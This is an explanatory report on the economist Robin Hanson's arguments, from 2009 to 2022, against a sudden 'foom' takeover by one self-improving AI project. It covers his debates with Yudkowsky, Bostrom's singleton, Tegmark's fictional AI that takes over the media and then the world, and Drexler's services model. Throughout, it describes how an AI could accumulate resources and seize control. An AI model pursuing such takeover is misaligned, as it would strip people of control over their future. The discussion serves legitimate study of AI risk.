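# Robin Hanson's skepticism about sudden AI takeover, 2009 to 2022

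## What did Hanson doubt, and what did he accept?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and one of the earliest critics of the idea that an artificial intelligence could suddenly take over the world. In this scenario, nicknamed "foom", roughly, one small AI project learns to improve its own AI, the improved AI finds further improvements faster, and within weeks or so the project is more powerful than everyone else on Earth combined. Hanson put the chance of this below 1%, though he never called it impossible. After 2008 he kept returning to the question on the blog Overcoming Bias, often because someone had published a new argument for worry that, in his view, assumed foom.

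Hanson's university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, which he describes as AI research. Overcoming Bias began as a group blog. Until 2009, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky is the AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on making advanced AI safe. In late 2008 the two argued about foom at length on the blog, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI reprinted the exchange as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

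Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that Engelbart failed because he had only a few key insights, while useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that the team failed because too little of what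 it produced increased its power to produce more. Engelbart's history fits both accounts, since his tools helped people invent but didn't invent anything themselves.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person for ninety minutes in the summer of 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. Both sides lost votes to the undecided, but Hanson lost fewer. He made little of the win, remarking that contrarians usually "win" such debates.

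### What foom requires

Hanson gave his fullest definition of the scenario in 2017. It begins with one AI system and a small supporting team, both tiny on a global scale. The team finds a large innovation in the system's architecture. Hanson uses "architecture" to mean a discrete design change with big consequences, as opposed to the adjustment of many details. The system then performs so much better that the team and the AI together quickly find several related innovations, which improve it again. Hanson said the scenario could also begin if the system reached a threshold past which increases in size brought disproportionately large gains in ability.

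Meanwhile the rest of the world, including rival AI teams, improves much less. By the end the system outdoes the rest of the world combined in at least one key task. That task could be theft, where it takes resources from others and stops them from taking its own. It could also be innovation, where it gets better at a wide range of mental tasks faster than the whole world economy can. Either advantage lets it accumulate resources until it has in effect taken over. The whole process takes hours to months.

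Foom depends mainly on one team's AI gaining a large advantage over everyone else. If every team's AI speeds up together, the world may change very fast without anyone taking it over. So a person can believe that machines will far surpass human beings, perhaps soon, and that an economy of smart machines would grow much faster than today's, without believing in foom. Hanson compared the advantage foom needs to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also had the means to use it.

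Hanson described the sudden takeover he doubted as taking a few weeks in 2011, gave a weekend as the example in 2013, and allowed several months in 2017. The 2017 version is the fairer one to argue against, because a takeover in a weekend is much easier to doubt than one that takes several months.

### The quarrel over architecture

Two of the closing chapters in Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook are postscripts by Hanson. The first, "Debating Yudkowsky", came out days after the Jane Street event. It reduces the dispute to the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. Hanson ruled out the ordinary advantages of machines over brains, such as fast hardware and rewritable code, because every AI team would have them, and a team needs something the others lack to pull away from them.

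Yudkowsky had given six reasons to expect big insights of this kind, and Hanson answered each. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which suggested to Yudkowsky a common factor that a designer could improve. Hanson replied that the same pattern could arise because clever people marry each other, or from an overall feature of brain chemistry, even if high and low scorers' brains had the same design. He suggested that human errors in reasoning might be a tradeoff for thinking quickly and with few mental resources. Yudkowsky took science as a sign of how much a new way of thinking can add. Hanson replied that science needed enough people in communication with one another, but no change in the brain.

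The hardest case for Hanson's view was how completely humans have outdone chimpanzees, their close relatives. He attributed the difference to culture, the accumulation of useful behavior that people copy from one another, which was helped by language, free hands and wider travel. Culture brings little benefit until the support for it passes a threshold, and then the benefit is enormous. This explains human dominance without any major advance in architecture, but it doesn't rule out that such an advance could still be found. The threshold is also an example of a small difference with a huge result, which is the sort of thing that worried Yudkowsky.

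Hanson cited Doug Lenat in support of his view. Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb and the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat had concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of mental content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson admitted that Lenat's next system, Cyc, held a great deal of content and still did not learn fast. Hanson concluded in the postscript that superintelligences will exist, but that their abilities will come mainly from vast content and computing power, with general architecture adding little. He therefore thought it "quite unlikely" that one team's discovery could take it from tiny to world ruler in a few weeks. He later framed the question in terms of lumpiness, meaning how much of the value of progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He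 thought minds and programs combine a great many modules, each doing a narrow task, and he saw no single place to improve them all.

### Three earlier jumps

In the second postscript, "Foom Debate, Again" (February 2013), Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's complaint that arguments about AI turn into "reference class tennis", in which each player refuses to leave a favorite analogy. Yudkowsky had written that Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson denied that he had one true analogy. He answered that foom would be a sudden, lasting rise in the growth of the world's overall capacity, and that there have been three such rises before, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He took from them only "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior", a starting estimate to adjust with further evidence.

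That estimate goes against foom in several ways. Such jumps are very rare, the gains spread more equally with each of the three, and the cause each time seems to have been a better way to share innovations. Hanson had developed this last point a month earlier in "A History of Foom", reprinted in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's posts. For early humans the key was culture, because reliable copying let useful behavior build up without waiting for genetic change. For farmers it was long-distance trade, because buyers could use the innovation in a seed or tame animal without learning how it was bred. In Hanson's account, the first gains of the industrial revolution also came from farming. Amateur experimenters ran many small local trials and used journals and meetings to report what worked to others with similar crops and climates. Machines then made sharing easier still,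 because they depend less on local conditions. UberTool keeps its discoveries to itself, so it looks like a poor candidate for the fourth jump.

Hanson granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. But he argued that one more new factor was no strong reason to expect a leap in growth, because dozens of such factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and overall growth had leapt and stayed high only three times. He wanted to judge the matter mostly with categories from the economics of growth, which researchers had tested on real cases. Yudkowsky instead compared changes in the basic process that produces good designs, mainly the start of natural selection and the arrival of humans.

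Both lists are very short, and both include humans. Hanson's trend toward more equal gains also relies on farming and industry, where latecomers could copy the leaders and still do well, as chimpanzees could not. The two men were more or less arguing about whether advanced AI would resemble the case of the latecomer farmers or that of the chimpanzees, and three cases are too few to settle that.

### What Hanson granted

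Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much else. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, another chapter of their ebook, repeats the points of agreement that Hanson listed in 2008: machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should be thinking about how to make it "friendly". Their large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it under 1% and Yudkowsky over 10%. Hanson nonetheless said at Jane Street that somebody should be working on the problem and that he was glad it was Yudkowsky.

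In 2014 Hanson wrote that he had always found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than humans at pretty much all mental tasks. The world economy takes about fifteen years to double, and he thought smarter machines might make it grow much faster, with some places gaining sooner than others. In his closing statement in 2011, he said, "The issue is, how local will it be?"

Some of his colleagues thought this conceded far too much. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013) when the ebook appeared, agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual and decentralized but was surprised that he granted superintelligence at all. Caplan argued that clever people do not make themselves steadily cleverer, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers answered that people have no good way to rewrite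 their own brains, whereas a program may be able to rewrite its code, and that a process can level off far above anything human. Hanson's position does not depend on either of Caplan's arguments, because it allows machines to become arbitrarily capable, provided that no single project gets there far ahead of the rest.

In a later interview, Hanson still gave the fast takeover less than a 1% chance. Richard Hanania's introduction to the interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, adds that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, under rulers unlikely to be very similar to us.

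Hanson saw one possible route to a sudden gain, through brain emulation. An emulation, or "em", is software that copies the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do what that brain does. Hanson thought emulations were more likely than hand-written AI to come first (Yudkowsky thought the reverse), and in 2016 he published *The Age of Em*, a book about a world of such copies. An emulation that almost works is not much use, but a working one gains all at once a whole set of abilities that took evolution a very long time to develop. Hanson's objection that software improves through many small steps has much less force here, because the project copies existing intelligence instead of writing it piece by piece.

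Hanson distinguished a sudden gain for the world from a takeover by one team. When an audience member at Jane Street pressed him, he imagined emulations that run twenty times faster than human brains, but that no team can run much more cheaply than its rivals. The result, he said, is a new and faster-growing economy in which no group has a local advantage. Yudkowsky then cited Shulman's analysis that a firm whose emulations ran just 10% faster would soon sell to the entire market. But he also cited a study, which Hanson had blogged about a few days before, that found factories differing fivefold in productivity, with the worse ones taking ten years to go out of business. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life", but only because real markets are inefficient. In 2014 Hanson conceded a little more. He said he could not see how one project might raise its intelligence vastly faster than the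 rest of the world, but he set emulation aside as the case where a lot of intelligence might perhaps move from humans to machines at once.

### The posts in order

The dates below come mostly from Hanania's list of Hanson's writings, from Panickssery's collection and from the ebook.

- **10 October 2009**, "Prefer Law to Values": on relying on law more than on shared values.
- **21 June 2011**, "The Betterness Explosion": on why innovations that help with nearly everything are rare.
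- **3 July 2011**, "Debating Yudkowsky": the first postscript, on architecture.
- **20 January 2013**, "A History of Foom": on what caused the three earlier jumps in growth.
- **18 February 2013**, "Foom Debate, Again": the second postscript, on which past events to learn from.
- **24 July 2014**, "I Still Don't Get Foom": a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- **August 2017**, "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now": the definition of foom, and the claim that the case for early work on AI risk depends largely on it.
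- **14 February 2019**, "How Lumpy AI Services?": on Eric Drexler's proposal that many bounded services could supply what people expect from one general AI, and on how far it is efficient for a single system to do many tasks.
- **10 April 2019**, "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?": on the danger that AI systems acting for people will serve other ends.
- **6 May 2022**, Hanson's *Foom update*: on how people have usually waited for concrete examples of a powerful new thing before working out how to control it.
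- **23 June 2022**, Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk?*: another attempt to explain the reasoning, from a self-described "relative skeptic" whom others in the discussion had not engaged for years.

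## Why did Hanson expect many teams and systems to advance together?

Hanson explained how he thought AI improves in "I Still Don't Get Foom", his July 2014 reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A graph in the book shows one project's AI rising past the ability of a single adult human, then past a "crossover" where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and then past the combined ability of all humanity. Bostrom thought this takeoff was more likely to last minutes to years than decades. Unless the projects collaborated widely beforehand, he expected the first to complete a takeoff to become a "singleton", a single power that rules the world. He based his view of the delays between projects on the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets.

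Hanson noticed that the graph shows everyone else's abilities as flat lines. He took this to mean that the project shares nothing with the rest of the world, and that the tools other people can buy hardly improve while the project's abilities climb. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, so he asked what could let one small project innovate so much faster.

Hanson defined "intelligence" as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over a great many of them. He argued that most such tasks need many modules working together. Evolution has filled the human brain with good modules, and programmers have spent seventy years building libraries of software ones. Hanson also used modules to offer another explanation for the common factor that Yudkowsky saw in human ability. Different tasks draw on many of the same modules, so people who do well at one task would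 tend to do well at others even if the quality of each module varied independently.

Writing better software is another mental task, in which programmers improve modules, add new ones and look for new ways to combine them. The work is slow because software is fragile, and a module that does well in one setting often fails in a slightly different one. Much innovation therefore consists of making new modules that closely resemble old ones. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than the rest of the world across that range, a system would need about as many modules, all of them much better. Hanson thought a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that many.

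Hanson accepted that better software makes it easier to write more software. But this feedback helps everyone, and gives a project no lead unless it works much more strongly inside the project than outside. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the discovery. A team can keep its improvements to itself, but it then gives up that revenue.

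Hanson also doubted that a clever overall design could replace all this detailed work. In his own AI research, which had ended about twenty years earlier, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. That research came before large neural networks became dominant, so it is weak evidence about later designs. He was hardly more hopeful about a team that specialized in the theory of learning, because being much better at learning would mean being better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

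Hanson pointed out that industry needed thousands of inventions and that thousands of people run it in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard only that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith who creates an industry by himself and uses it to make everyone in town obey him. Hanson compared Bostrom's project to that blacksmith.

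Hanson had made the same point earlier in two parodies. In "Is The City-ularity Near?" (2010), very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a city in which each improvement makes the next one more valuable, everyone pays trillions of dollars to move there, and the designers spend the money on a war machine and enslave everyone else. Hanson wrote that nobody fears this because a city works well mostly by getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on one another too intricately for anyone to redesign the whole at once. In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), someone finds a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer and better at improving the theory, and soon owns or conquers the world. Hanson complained that people who feared foom used "intelligence" to mean little more than being mentally better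 at everything, and that very few theories are useful across so wide a range.

Hanson assumed the disputed point in both parodies. A city is very expensive to rebuild, whereas a programmer can copy a program for almost nothing and try thousands of variants. He also allowed an exception, but only for artificial restrictions, such as a drug that leaves someone barely able to think. Taking away the drug would improve many of that person's abilities at once. But an AI with a poor general method of learning might be in much the same position, and the team that fixed the method would improve thousands of abilities without working on each one.

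### The arithmetic of overtaking

A short calculation shows how much depends on the difference between the project's growth and everyone else's. The numbers are only an illustration, apart from the fifteen years that Hanson gives for the world economy to double. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity, and that both grow exponentially at steady rates. The project catches up at time

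t = ln(1,000,000) / (g_project − g_world)

The top of the fraction is about 13.8, or twenty doublings. To fit them into ten weeks while the rest of the world doesn't grow, the project has to double its capacity every 3.5 days, more than 1,500 times as fast as the world economy doubles. If the rest of the world doubles every week, the project needs twenty weeks at that same pace. If the two growth rates are equal, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the project never catches up, however fast both grow.

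The takeover scenario depends less on the project's tiny starting size than on its growing much faster than the rest of the world. At one doubling a week, a project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity would need ten weeks to catch up, compared with twenty for one that starts with a millionth. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* puts a similar condition on the usual argument for a singleton: an AI that can improve itself gains a compounding advantage, but it ends up in control only if improving itself is the fastest route to progress.

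A weak point in Hanson's argument is that the formula leaves out head starts. Rivals might speed up just as much as the leader, but later, and even a short delay matters if the doubling time is much shorter. If capacity doubles every 3.5 days, a project that starts a week before an equal rival will be four times as capable when the rival starts. If capacity doubles every six hours, the same week makes it more than 250 million times as capable.

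How long a lead lasts depends on how easily others can copy it. Hanson's 2008 post "Friendliness Factors", included in his ebook with Yudkowsky, lists what widens and narrows such leads. A lead tends to be larger when earlier wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy from one another, share standards or can find out what the others are doing. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but thought it also mattered a great deal how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

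### Tegmark's story and the human example

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story about a project that grows in this way. A small team sets an AI to work on a single task, programming AI systems. It starts out worse than people at this, but within five hours it has redesigned its software four times and become superhuman. After another five hours it can earn money by doing half the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Within three days it is making world-class animated films. Over the next few months it takes over the news media, education and finally the world, and no other team comes close.

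Hanson's review *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017) points out that Tegmark's AI does all this without vast amounts of hardware or large sets of examples to learn from. It first becomes generally clever and then picks up whatever skills it wants. Hanson wrote that if people learned this way, they would spend their early years on critical thinking and other general methods, and only then apply their brilliance to something useful. Real students mostly learn specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying them to anything else. They struggle even when an exam question differs slightly from what they heard in a lecture a month before. A machine might generalize much better than people do, but this evidence shows how much better Tegmark's AI would have to be.

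Hanson mainly objected that Tegmark assumes the crucial premise. Tegmark suspected that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the one evolution found. He also argued that a fast takeoff would leave rivals no time to copy the leader, and that people have coordinated over larger and larger distances throughout history. Hanson replied that the point about rivals concerns the consequences of a fast takeoff, not its likelihood, and that a slow historical trend toward coordination hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over. His objection is fair for the fast scenario, but Tegmark's book also explores slower takeoffs and worlds with several AIs, and Tegmark denied that foom was his main argument for concern.

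Human evolution was the hardest case for Hanson in 2011, and it is also the best example on Tegmark's side. Hanson agreed that the closest precedent was probably the time when our ancestors acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another. He answered that these abilities did not appear suddenly either, and that humans then took roughly a million years to take over. This makes human evolution a poor model for a takeover in weeks. But early humans could not redesign their own brains and had to wait decades for each new generation, so their pace is little evidence of how fast software could advance. Their history is also less reassuring about whether others will keep up, since chimpanzees never kept up with humans.

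### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained that chimpanzees fell behind because the genetic improvements in our ancestors' brains never got into the chimpanzee gene pool. But knowledge does spread between countries. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. So Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that sharing keeps competitors close together, but he was less sure that AI projects would share.

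Most of the paper is about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gets when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on k, the average number of neutrons released by the fissions that one neutron causes. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one.

If k is below one for AI, self-improvement dies out. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that does an amount of work w and improves by only log(w). With 1,000 units of work, for instance, the first gain is about 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the total gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view. If k is far above one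 and the returns come quickly, the first AI to reach that point can improve enormously before anyone else reacts.

Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because evolution did not seem to need ever greater effort to produce better brains. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. People also had no way to reinvest their gains from farming, science and computers in bigger or faster brains, but an AI could reinvest its gains that way.

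Yudkowsky also used the chain reaction to question Hanson's reliance on past growth. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. If it had reached the same k from the prompt neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood the physics well enough to keep the reactor under control, but he could not have learned of this danger from a graph of its earlier output. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood minds nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium. His argument weakens Hanson's forecast but doesn't provide a better one, because he had no measurement of k for AI and presented the whole question as an open problem.

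Who benefits from high returns also depends on whether projects share their improvements. Yudkowsky described two extremes. In one, a few projects keep their research secret, and their designs differ too much for them to trade improvements. In the other, there are many similar AIs, and selling an improvement to all of them pays better than hoarding it, much as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel than by keeping it to himself. Yudkowsky leaned toward the first, mainly because he expected returns large enough to outweigh everything else. If someone found a trick that led to superintelligence in five seconds, he noted, no rival would find it in the same five seconds. But he had shifted significantly toward thinking that many AIs might advance together, both because of Hanson's argument and because open-source chess programs had improved faster as a result of their makers sharing algorithms.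 Even then, he added, people could be left behind, because new algorithms can't easily be installed in a human brain.

### One agent or many services?

Up to this point the dispute was about the lumpiness of innovation. Even with steady, widely shared innovation, an economy could end up with a few huge AI systems if one system can do many tasks much more efficiently than separate systems can. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses this lumpiness of tasks in response to a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology.

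In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thought that many AI services, each with a limited job, could together do everything a superintelligent agent could. He called this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, in contrast to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. One service might interpret a person's request, another suggest ways to carry it out, and others build, test and monitor the result. Learning a task would be a separate service from doing it. AI would still help to improve AI, but usually with people involved, and no single system would rewrite itself.

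Hanson liked the idea and connected it to the old economic question of why some firms are large. A firm tends to do better by making a part than by buying it when the work has to fit closely with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract with an outside supplier. Hanson argued that without such reasons, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow so large. Hanson suspected that people who expected one giant AI were making the same mistake. If large AI firms were the danger, he wanted governments to remove other causes of large technology firms, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

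Drexler's critics thought the economics would favor one big system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quoted, agreed that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought deep learning had shown that a system trained end to end outperforms one that people have divided into parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, so he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it.

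Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo used writing the post as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so a single system with those faculties may need fewer resources than many services that each need them. Ngo didn't deny that a powerful AI might have modules, but he objected to requiring that people be able to specify or understand what each one does.

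He also doubted that the services would stay separate. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then combine the AIs and tell them to maximize shareholder value. Any system that combines services for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and if it had its own goals, it could use the services to pursue them.

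Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), was more sympathetic but only mildly persuaded. He imagined people using AI services to cure cancer and stopping to check that each smaller goal was safe. A unified agent might find a cure hours or months sooner. McCluskey had not thought of a realistic case where such a delay would give people a strong incentive to use a unified agent, but he found the cancer example uncomfortably close. He also thought modularity mattered less in machine learning than in ordinary software.

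Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and that much larger ones would need more. He complained that people worried about AI were too quick to dismiss the history of software and business as irrelevant. That history is relevant, but the comparison with firms is limited because a firm that takes on more work has to hire and manage more people, whereas a company with a capable model can run another copy. One system can therefore take on many tasks much more cheaply than one firm can.

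### General models with specialized parts

Since then, the models themselves have developed as Shah and Ngo expected. Drexler's examples of AI services in use included translation, image recognition and speech recognition, which were mostly done by separate systems. By 2026 a few general-purpose models can do all of these and also write essays and software. Training a better model can improve many of these skills at once, which counts against Hanson's view that there is no single place to improve intelligence.

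The products built around the models look more like what Hanson and Drexler had in mind. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents built on a language model, with separate modules for profiling, memory, planning and action. The "super agents" in *Toward Super Agent System with Hybrid AI Routers* (2025) use outside tools and resources for tasks ranging from sending emails to scientific research. Hanson was right that broad systems would need a good deal of structure. But separate modules don't always mean separate abilities, because the same model may plan, write and check under different instructions.

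*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) goes much further toward services, proposing to replace the universal model with many specialized ones, partly to save energy and money. An "orchestrator" would work out what the user wants, divide the job and send each piece to a specialized model. Two technical standards, MCP and A2A, already let agents from different companies find one another and work together. A hospital's agent could work with an insurer's agent and one on the patient's phone to arrange an appointment, without any company owning the whole exchange. This would make it easier to buy a service than to build it, which on Hanson's theory should favor smaller systems. In March 2026, though, replacing the large general models was still only a proposal. The orchestrator would also decide how to use all the other systems, which is the job that worried Ngo.

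Several companies offer models that each do a very wide range of tasks, so building a general system doesn't require one company to be far ahead of the others. A single system can handle many tasks even when innovation comes in many small steps. Hanson could therefore be right that no single project will outgrow the rest of the world, even if Ngo and Shah are right that general systems beat collections of services.

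## Has AI progress come in large jumps by single teams?

In 2016 Hanson asked for data on how much AI progress comes in large jumps. A program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this confirmed his side of the foom debate. Hanson answered in "How Different AGI Software?" (2016), which begins by comparing firms with nations. A firm can do well with a small, secretive team, and one innovation can greatly improve one product. A nation combines the work of many teams, so a single innovation matters much less and growth is steadier. Hanson thought an AI able to do nearly every mental task in the economy would have a range more like a nation's. He saw the Go program as an ordinary narrow product, the kind that small teams sometimes improve greatly.

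People who expect foom must therefore think some AI software departs from the usual pattern, perhaps because it relies more on mathematics and basic theory. Hanson asked them to collect a formal dataset of software projects and innovations that included a group of AI programs with unusually wide scope and unusually large gains. Anyone could then use the statistics to estimate the chance that one small team would end up with much of the value of human-level AI.

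One reader gave a small example from Arimaa, a board game at which a computer had recently beaten the best human player. The winning program gained about 400 rating points in a year. Two changes brought 80 points each, a few brought 25 to 35, and many brought less. This fits Hanson's picture of progress through many small steps, though the two largest changes account for about 40% of the gain. Nobody seems to have built the full dataset. In 2016 it would have contained hardly any broad AI programs, the kind in dispute.

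### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned only by playing against itself. At each move it used the network's suggestions to search ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, and training adjusted the network toward those moves, which improved later searches. After three days it played at a superhuman level, and it became the strongest version yet.

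In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky explained why he counted this as evidence against Hanson's view. Go players had spent centuries working out tactics and opening patterns. Hanson expected the need for such accumulated knowledge to slow AI down, but AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. Hanson also expected progress in any one field to need components from many companies, but a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design. Yudkowsky thought that if others couldn't copy it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

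Yudkowsky also pointed out that in two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he said that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, and that the world had therefore turned out more extreme than his own position.

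Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said these tools had not brought human-level AI close because most problems need complicated combinations of tools, as he had long argued about modules. He granted that architecture can matter a lot within one simple tool. He also accepted that if a few obvious combinations were enough for almost every job, the team that found the last missing tool might foom. He doubted that so few would be enough, but agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

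Several readers thought Hanson was giving the AlphaGo Zero result almost no weight. One pointed out that older game programs needed complicated combinations of parts to represent a game's structure, and that AlphaGo Zero had replaced some of these with one method. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the step from N simple general tools to N + 1. This understates the result a little, because a tool that makes several others unnecessary is evidence that broad systems may need less complexity than he thought.

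Another reader suggested that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Large language models have since provided some of this evidence, because developers have improved them partly by training similar networks with more data and computing power. But rivals can use a simple method too, so Yudkowsky could be right about architecture without any one team getting far ahead.

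### One large jump or two

In March 2018 Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a big earthquake. Everyone already expects a big earthquake occasionally, so one shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often they happen. He had earlier made the same point about terror attacks. A big attack is weak evidence that attacks are getting worse, and each day without one is even weaker evidence that they aren't, so the evidence from the whole record may cancel out. He conceded that two large AI jumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

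Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the idea that AI progress is unusually lumpy. If the idea is right, a very large jump has a one in five chance of happening in any year, and if it is wrong, one in nine. A jump is then 1.8 times as likely if the idea is right, and by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by that ratio:

odds after = odds before × 1.8

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. One jump raises the odds to 0.2, or about 17%. A second, independent jump raises them to 0.36, or about 26%. A year without a jump multiplies the odds by 0.9, so six such years after a single jump bring the chance back to just under 10%.

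How far a jump should move someone toward Yudkowsky's view depends mostly on how much more likely the jump was on his view than on Hanson's. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero should have been very surprising on Hanson's view. If it was ten times as likely on Yudkowsky's, that single jump would move someone who gave his view a 10% chance to about 53%. A second jump should move them again only if it is independent of the first. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from the same laboratory and played the same game, so they shouldn't count as two jumps.

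AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess equaled a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare, and the group had verified only around five across all technologies. It had not checked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for several games, was one.

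AI Impacts would expect more jumps in AI if recent progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Prior effort matters because a system that plays many games can look like a huge advance if hardly anyone had tried to build one before. Go meets this condition more easily, since programmers had worked on it for decades. The group also considered the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. Discovering such an algorithm might cause a jump. But if researchers already have it, most of the remaining work may be getting enough hardware to run it, which would usually bring steadier progress.

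### The citation test

On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world actually ending. Hanson's March 2018 post offered a test that anyone could run with existing data. Bigger advances tend to attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually lumpy too. A recent paper in *Science* had reported that citations follow nearly the same curve in most fields once each paper's count, c, is divided by the average for its field and year, c₀:

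relative citations = c / c₀

A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3, the same as one with 15 citations in a field that averages 5. The distribution of scores is roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Machine learning would depart from this pattern if a few huge advances received a much larger share of the citations than in other fields. Hanson expected no large difference. Nobody seems to have published a result for machine learning.

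Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Hanson himself soon noted that citations might depend only on a paper's rank within its field. Suppose the best paper in one field is worth ten times as much as the second best, and in another field only twice as much. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper about twice as often as the second best, the citation curves will match even though progress is lumpier in the first field. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that fields differ so much in lumpiness. He added that data on the value of patents might be a more direct test.

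Readers also objected that companies may keep their biggest advances secret, in which case the published papers would leave out the largest jumps. Hanson replied that the excitement about machine learning came from published results, so the lumpiness should be visible in them. This was a good answer for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had published, but it is weaker for companies that keep their best work secret.

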